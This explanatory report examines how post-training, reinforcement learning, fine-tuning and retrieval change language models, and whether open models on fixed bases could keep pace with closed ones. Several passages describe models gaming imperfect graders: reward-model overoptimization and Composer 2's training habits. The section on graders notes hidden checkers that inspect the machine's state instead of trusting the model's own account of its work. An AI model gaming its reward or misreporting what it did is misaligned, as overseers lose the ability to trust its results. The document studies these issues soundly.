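Qu proposes testing a model before training to find out what it lacks. The developer measures how often the model solves complete problems, and separately whether it can do each necessary step when given the rest. If it sometimes solves complete problems, reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent. If it can do each step but almost never combines them, it may first need worked examples that combine them. If it can't do the steps, it needs new training data.

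Qu tested three small models on artificial tasks. Some versions could carry out every step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on examples of combining the steps, they improved substantially. *Select and Improve* reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems.

Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the result and a strong base model can already do most of the steps. Tool use has the same advantages when success is easy to check. K3.1 Pro, for instance, improved far more at command-line work than at research physics.

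These gains transfer only weakly to other subjects. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved results on mathematics tests of every difficulty, but it barely helped with programming or science questions and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues did find some transfer to an unfamiliar planning task, BoxNet, where mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

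A developer who wants broad improvement therefore needs a broad range of training tasks. Broader training need not reduce the gains in any one subject by much. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, the fitted ceiling for mathematics was 59.5%, compared with 61% when they trained on mathematics alone, a difference within their margin of error.

### What models forget

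Training on one subject can make a model worse at others. Cheng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. They applied each method to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions.

Reinforcement learning made both models better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting, and it made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse in many areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. On a graduate-level science test, it did better than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher was also a Qwen model, so its solutions were probably closer to what the Qwen student would have written.

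Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to which problem-solving methods each kind of training reinforces. Ideal reinforcement learning keeps every method that works, whereas supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the methods the teacher used. If the teacher always uses algebra, a student that sometimes tried every case will do so less and less, and will do worse on any task that requires trying every case.

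Real reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of methods a model uses, though less drastically. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions and used a language model to identify the strategy in each response. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search. The base model might also have used binary search with more attempts.

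Supervised fine-tuning may look worse here than it should, because its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 50 times that of reinforcement learning. Larger updates can do more damage to other skills. Cheng and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model trains on text it generated itself. If so, on-policy distillation should reduce forgetting while letting the model learn from a teacher.

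### Teaching facts and looking them up

Facts are much harder to add than skills. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues prompted a Google model repeatedly to find out which facts it could already recall. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it also made more mistakes about other facts it could previously recall.

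A plausible reason is that the training taught the model to answer confidently even when it had no relevant knowledge. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, but the model had learned few of the new facts by then. Fine-tuning worked best on facts the model already recalled some of the time, which is another example of elicitation.

Even a fact that a model has learned can be hard to use. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as who composed a particular piece of music. A model that learned to name the piece from the composer could not name the composer from the piece. A fact may have to appear in many forms, as well-known facts do in pretraining text, before a model can use it flexibly.

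Continued pretraining is better suited to adding knowledge because it can supply that variety. Cursor found that it reliably improved scores on knowledge tests. Even so, a small number of documents may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about events after their pretraining. Mistral-7B answered about 48% correctly. Next-token training on articles about the events raised accuracy to only about 50%, or 59% when the researchers added paraphrased versions. Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, raised accuracy to about 88% without changing the weights.

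Retrieval therefore largely replaces stored knowledge for facts that are written down and searchable. It also covers events too recent for any released base model to have learned, and developers can correct a document much more easily than a model's weights. Reinforcement learning can also help by teaching a model when to search and how to use one result to find the next, as Zhai and colleagues' agents learned to do.

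Retrieval works less well when the model cannot identify what to search for. A mathematician may notice that a problem resembles a theorem from another field, and a doctor may recognise a rare disease from an unusual combination of symptoms. A search tool can provide the theorem or a description of the disease, but only if something in the problem leads the model to search for it. The model also needs enough background knowledge to interpret what it finds and detect errors in the sources.

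### Tasks that are hard to grade

No program can reliably check whether an essay is interesting or whether advice is wise. Developers often train a separate reward model on human preferences and use its scores instead, but this changes the shape of the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained a language model to please the smaller ones. The score from the large model followed

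gain = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly errors in the smaller reward model undo the improvement. The score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, even while the smaller reward model continues to report progress. A larger reward model delays the fall. With a program that checks answers correctly, wasted compute is usually the main cost of training too long, whereas with an imperfect judge the model can get worse.

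The same problem affects the less measurable parts of coding. Checking whether a program passes its tests is easier than judging whether its code and explanations are pleasant to read. Cursor found that Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another point used none of its tools except the command line. Cursor watched for such habits during training and occasionally added rewards to discourage them. This worked because people could recognise the bad habits, which becomes harder when judging the work requires more expertise than the graders have.

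## Whether fixed base models could keep the frontier moving

The most capable AI models are currently closed. Whether post-training alone could keep advancing the frontier depends on which developers stop pretraining and which models the others can still learn from.

### Three ways pretraining could slow down

In a closed slowdown, the closed laboratories stop improving their models while open developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu keep pretraining. The most important evidence is then how far the open models are behind the closed ones and how fast they improve with new bases, and how much post-training can add to an old base is secondary.

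In a general freeze, no developer pretrains a larger base, but each can keep post-training the bases it has. Closed developers would probably keep their lead at first because their existing bases are better. Open developers could still learn from closed models. The best evidence on this case comes from successive releases on one base and measurements of how reinforcement learning gains grow with compute.

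The hardest case is an isolated open ecosystem, which has only the bases already released and no closed models to learn from. R1-Zero and the trillion-parameter Ring model are the most relevant evidence, because both improved greatly on a raw base without imitating a stronger model. Composer 2.5 and K3.1 Pro are newer but less relevant, because Cursor used continued pretraining for Composer 2.5 and K3.1 Pro may have learned from Claude.

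### How far behind open models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Raschka later estimated a similar lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro.

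The lag is usually longer on specialised tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag for cyber tasks alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer measurements.

| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
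| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again, since the two organisations use different tests.

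An average lag can also hide tasks that open models can't yet do at all. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, K3 never got as far as running code of its choice through any of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still beat GLM-5.2.

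Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months. The post also mentions that tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve them badly.

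### Why the lag says little about a world without new bases

Open developers kept pretraining throughout the period these figures cover. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) confirms that Moonshot made that model by continuing K2's pretraining, and DeepSeek moved to a base with 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Because the lag reflects how well open developers keep up when they can build new bases, it can't show what would have happened if they had stopped pretraining.

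The gap between open and closed models grew by only about one point between October 2025 and May 2026, so open models were improving almost as fast as the frontier, which Epoch AI estimates has recently gained 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, open models would close an 8-point gap in six or seven months if closed models stopped improving. They might take longer, because some of their progress came from imitating closed models.

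If the frontier stopped moving, a lag in months would also become misleading, and the gap in points would be the better measure. Suppose closed models stop improving with an 8-point lead, and open models gain 6 points over the next year. The gap falls to 2 points, but the lag roughly doubles to nearly 14 months, because the closed models passed the open models' new level almost two months before the closed models stopped improving.

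### Converting gains on one base into months

The ECI gives a rough idea of how much progress post-training can supply. From Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, the score rose 3.4 points, from 148.2 to 151.6. At the frontier's pace of 15 points a year, that gain equals 2.7 months of progress (12 × 3.4/15). The table applies the same calculation to other pairs, using scores and release dates from Epoch AI.

| Pair | Known extra pretraining | Gain in points | Months of frontier progress | Months between releases |
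|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to o3 | none | 17.9 | 14 to 15 | 4.8 |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7 | none | 3.2 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | none | 3.3 | 2.7 to 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | none | 3.4 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 to V3.2 | about 1.8 trillion tokens | 4.3 | 3.4 to 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.5 | about 15 trillion tokens | 2.6 | 2.1 to 2.2 | 2.7 |

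The largest gain in the first four rows, about 15 months, came when OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which the leading open models already do. The other three gains came from developers improving models that could already reason, and each was a little under three months.

Those three updates also took three months or less, so post-training kept up with the frontier during that period. It isn't clear how many such rounds one base can support. If a first round adds 3.3 points and each later round adds a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total approaches 3.3/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, that is 6.6 points, or between five and six months of progress. With r at 0.8, it is 16.5 points, or more than a year, and with r at 0.9, more than two years. No public series of releases is long enough to estimate r. Moonshot replaced the original K2 base after a year, having already pretrained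 it further.

Even the gains from single rounds of post-training are uncertain. The models in each pair may not share a base. Epoch AI lists the same estimated training compute for GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which is consistent with a common base, but OpenAI has not confirmed that o3 shares one with GPT-4o. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval is 145.1 to 154.6 for K2.5 and 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6, so a gain of 3.4 points could partly be noise. Some of the improvement may also have come from distilling closed models or from training on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

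A gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time either. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap between open and closed models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's average pace, 8 points would take six or seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months. The frontier moves in jumps and several companies take turns leading it, so the conversion depends on which models one compares, and an estimate of three months could easily be two or five.

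Gains from better scaffolds also can't simply be added to gains from post-training, because the two can overlap. *Thomson* (2026) reports the results of further post-training the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The original model averaged 65.1% with a single answer and 71.2% with a method that uses four times as much computing power per answer. The newly trained model scored 71.9% with a single answer and about 73.9% with the method. Training alone added 6.8 points and the method alone added 6.1, but together they added only about 8.8, so training had already provided most of the method's gain.

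### Moonshot's argument for larger bases

In its technical report, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), Moonshot argues against relying on fixed bases. As *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises it, developers can spend compute before deployment, on larger models and more data, or after it, on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Over the past two years, open developers have made rapid progress on reinforcement learning and reasoning but have barely scaled up their models and data, and most of their bases still have about a trillion parameters. If they all keep applying better post-training to bases of similar size, their models will become more alike and the gap to the best closed models will keep widening.

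Moonshot responded with K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, which Neurohive explains refers to pretraining, where K3 reaches the same prediction error as K2 with about 40% of the compute. Moonshot still places K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Some evidence suggests that open models were converging. In Epoch AI's data, the leading open models that four Chinese companies released in the second half of 2025 all scored between 144.6 and 146.5, while closed models rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August to 153.7 with GPT-5.2 in December. The four open models differed in size by a factor of more than four, so equal base size can't fully explain the convergence. They may also have converged because their developers published their methods and learned from the same teachers.

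The evidence for a widening gap is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose only from three months to four, and the gap AISI measured on cyber tasks narrowed. Parameter counts also leave out much of the pretraining. For K2.5, Moonshot nearly doubled the training data without making the model larger. Moonshot also had a reason to emphasise the benefits of a much larger base, because it had just spent a great deal on one. Its next release, K3.1 Pro, gained a lot from post-training alone.

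The argument also assumes that closed developers keep building better base models. If they stopped too, their only advantages would be their existing base models and any lead in post-training. Open developers might then fall behind only slowly or even catch up, although the frontier would probably advance more slowly than before.

### The case for long gains from post-training

The main reason to expect more from fixed base models is that the flattening curves in reinforcement learning experiments come from particular recipes and problem sets. A developer who runs out of useful mathematics problems can move on to programming, office software or scientific instruments. Each new kind of task may have its own curve, which starts where the model is still weak. Neurohive describes a chart in which K3's scores and its steps per task both rose as Moonshot spent more on reinforcement learning.

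Developers can also create new tasks automatically. Moonshot's agents searched the web to build a map of subjects, from broad fields down to narrow techniques. They then found papers, articles and code on chosen topics and turned them into training tasks. Because these tasks draw on outside information, they aren't limited to problems the model could have invented. But the model may still be unable to solve them, and it learns nothing from tasks it never solves.

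Automated research could make training more efficient. Neurohive reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the optimisation of Moonshot's kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a processor. In one case, it cut a kernel's running time from 283.6 milliseconds to 114.4. Faster kernels let a developer run more attempts on the same hardware, but more attempts add little when training has nearly reached its ceiling. Automated research would help a fixed base much more by finding better training methods, but AI agents still fall far short of the best human-built post-training on small models.

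*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests a less optimistic reading of the progress so far. Some developers now post-train on as much data as GPT-3 was pretrained on. Benchmarks often become too easy within about a year, which the paper attributes in large part to developers collecting examples and building practice environments similar to the benchmark tasks. Models trained this way may do well on tasks like those they practised but poorly on very different ones.

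If this is right, fixed bases could keep setting records wherever developers build enough practice tasks, while improving much less elsewhere. That might still be very valuable commercially, because most programming and office work resembles tasks that someone can build. It would help less with original research, where the important problems are often unlike earlier ones. K3.1 Pro's gain of only two points on research-level physics is consistent with this, although Moonshot may not have trained it much on physics. A good test would be to train one base in many new kinds of environments and then measure its progress on subjects that none of them covered.

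### Compute, environments and licences

The best open base models are now too large for most groups to train. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is more than seventeen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold, and training needs much more memory. K3 also uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 33 billion for K2, so generating an attempt of the same length takes about three times as much computation. With the computation needed for 48 attempts per problem on K2, a group could generate only about 15 on K3, and would see fewer of the rare successes that reinforcement learning depends on.

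Price lists give a rough idea of the cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and notes that Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute for closed models. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. Generating that many with K3, at 50,000 tokens each, would cost about $4 million at the output price, not counting the cost of updating the weights. A developer with its own hardware would pay less. Smaller open models can be far cheaper to run. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

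A freeze on pretraining would let developers that own large clusters shift some compute to reinforcement learning. This would help Moonshot or DeepSeek much more than a university. But serving customers requires the same processors. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power.

Environments are harder to obtain than the software that runs them. To train and evaluate K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) from about 1.5 million different prepared setups. It has released AgentENV, the system that manages these sandboxes, but not its training datasets. So other developers can run environments the same way, but must build or buy the tasks themselves.

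Good tasks also need graders that a model can't easily fool. Moonshot gave K3 feedback from one checker while a hidden checker tested it on different cases, and both inspected the state of the virtual computer instead of relying on K3's report of what it had done. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) adds that Moonshot kept switching the harness during training, using Claude Code and Codex as well as its own, so that K3 would not depend on a single set of tools. An open ecosystem could share such environments, but once every developer trains on them, they no longer work as independent tests.

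Licences are a smaller obstacle for now. Epoch AI classifies the licences of GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted. K3's weights are under Moonshot's own licence, which is more restrictive than the MIT License, although much of the supporting software has permissive terms, according to third-party notes on the release. Restrictive licences would matter more if no new base models were released, because companies that couldn't accept the strongest model's terms would have to keep using a weaker one.

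### Data for the next round of training

Post-trained models already produce much of the data for their successors. Moonshot used specialised versions of earlier Kimi models to write the examples of agent work for K3's supervised fine-tuning, then checked the examples with programs and people. It also trained K3's nine specialist teachers itself. An isolated open ecosystem could use the same method, but K3 is only partial evidence that it would work there, because Moonshot used the data to train a new and better base. On a fixed base, the student would start with roughly the same abilities as the model that wrote the examples, so it would learn only what checking and extra attempts had added.

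Repeated rounds could also reduce the variety they depend on. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained models of several sizes. For the smallest, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training made more tasks solvable, often by teaching basic skills such as how to write a valid request to a tool. For the largest, it made the models more likely to either succeed or fail consistently on a given task, and more tasks became unsolvable than solvable. With about 22 attempts per task, the largest base models overtook their post-trained versions in the number of tasks solved at least once, though they remained less consistent. This loss is a serious concern for the best open models, which are much larger than the small models that gained.

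Developers who still have the original base model can recover some of the lost variety. They can sample it many times on problems that the post-trained model never solves, keep the answers that pass a check, and add them to the next round of training data. This works only where a program or an expert can recognise a correct answer. Some open releases include only the post-trained model, which may already have lost these rare solutions.
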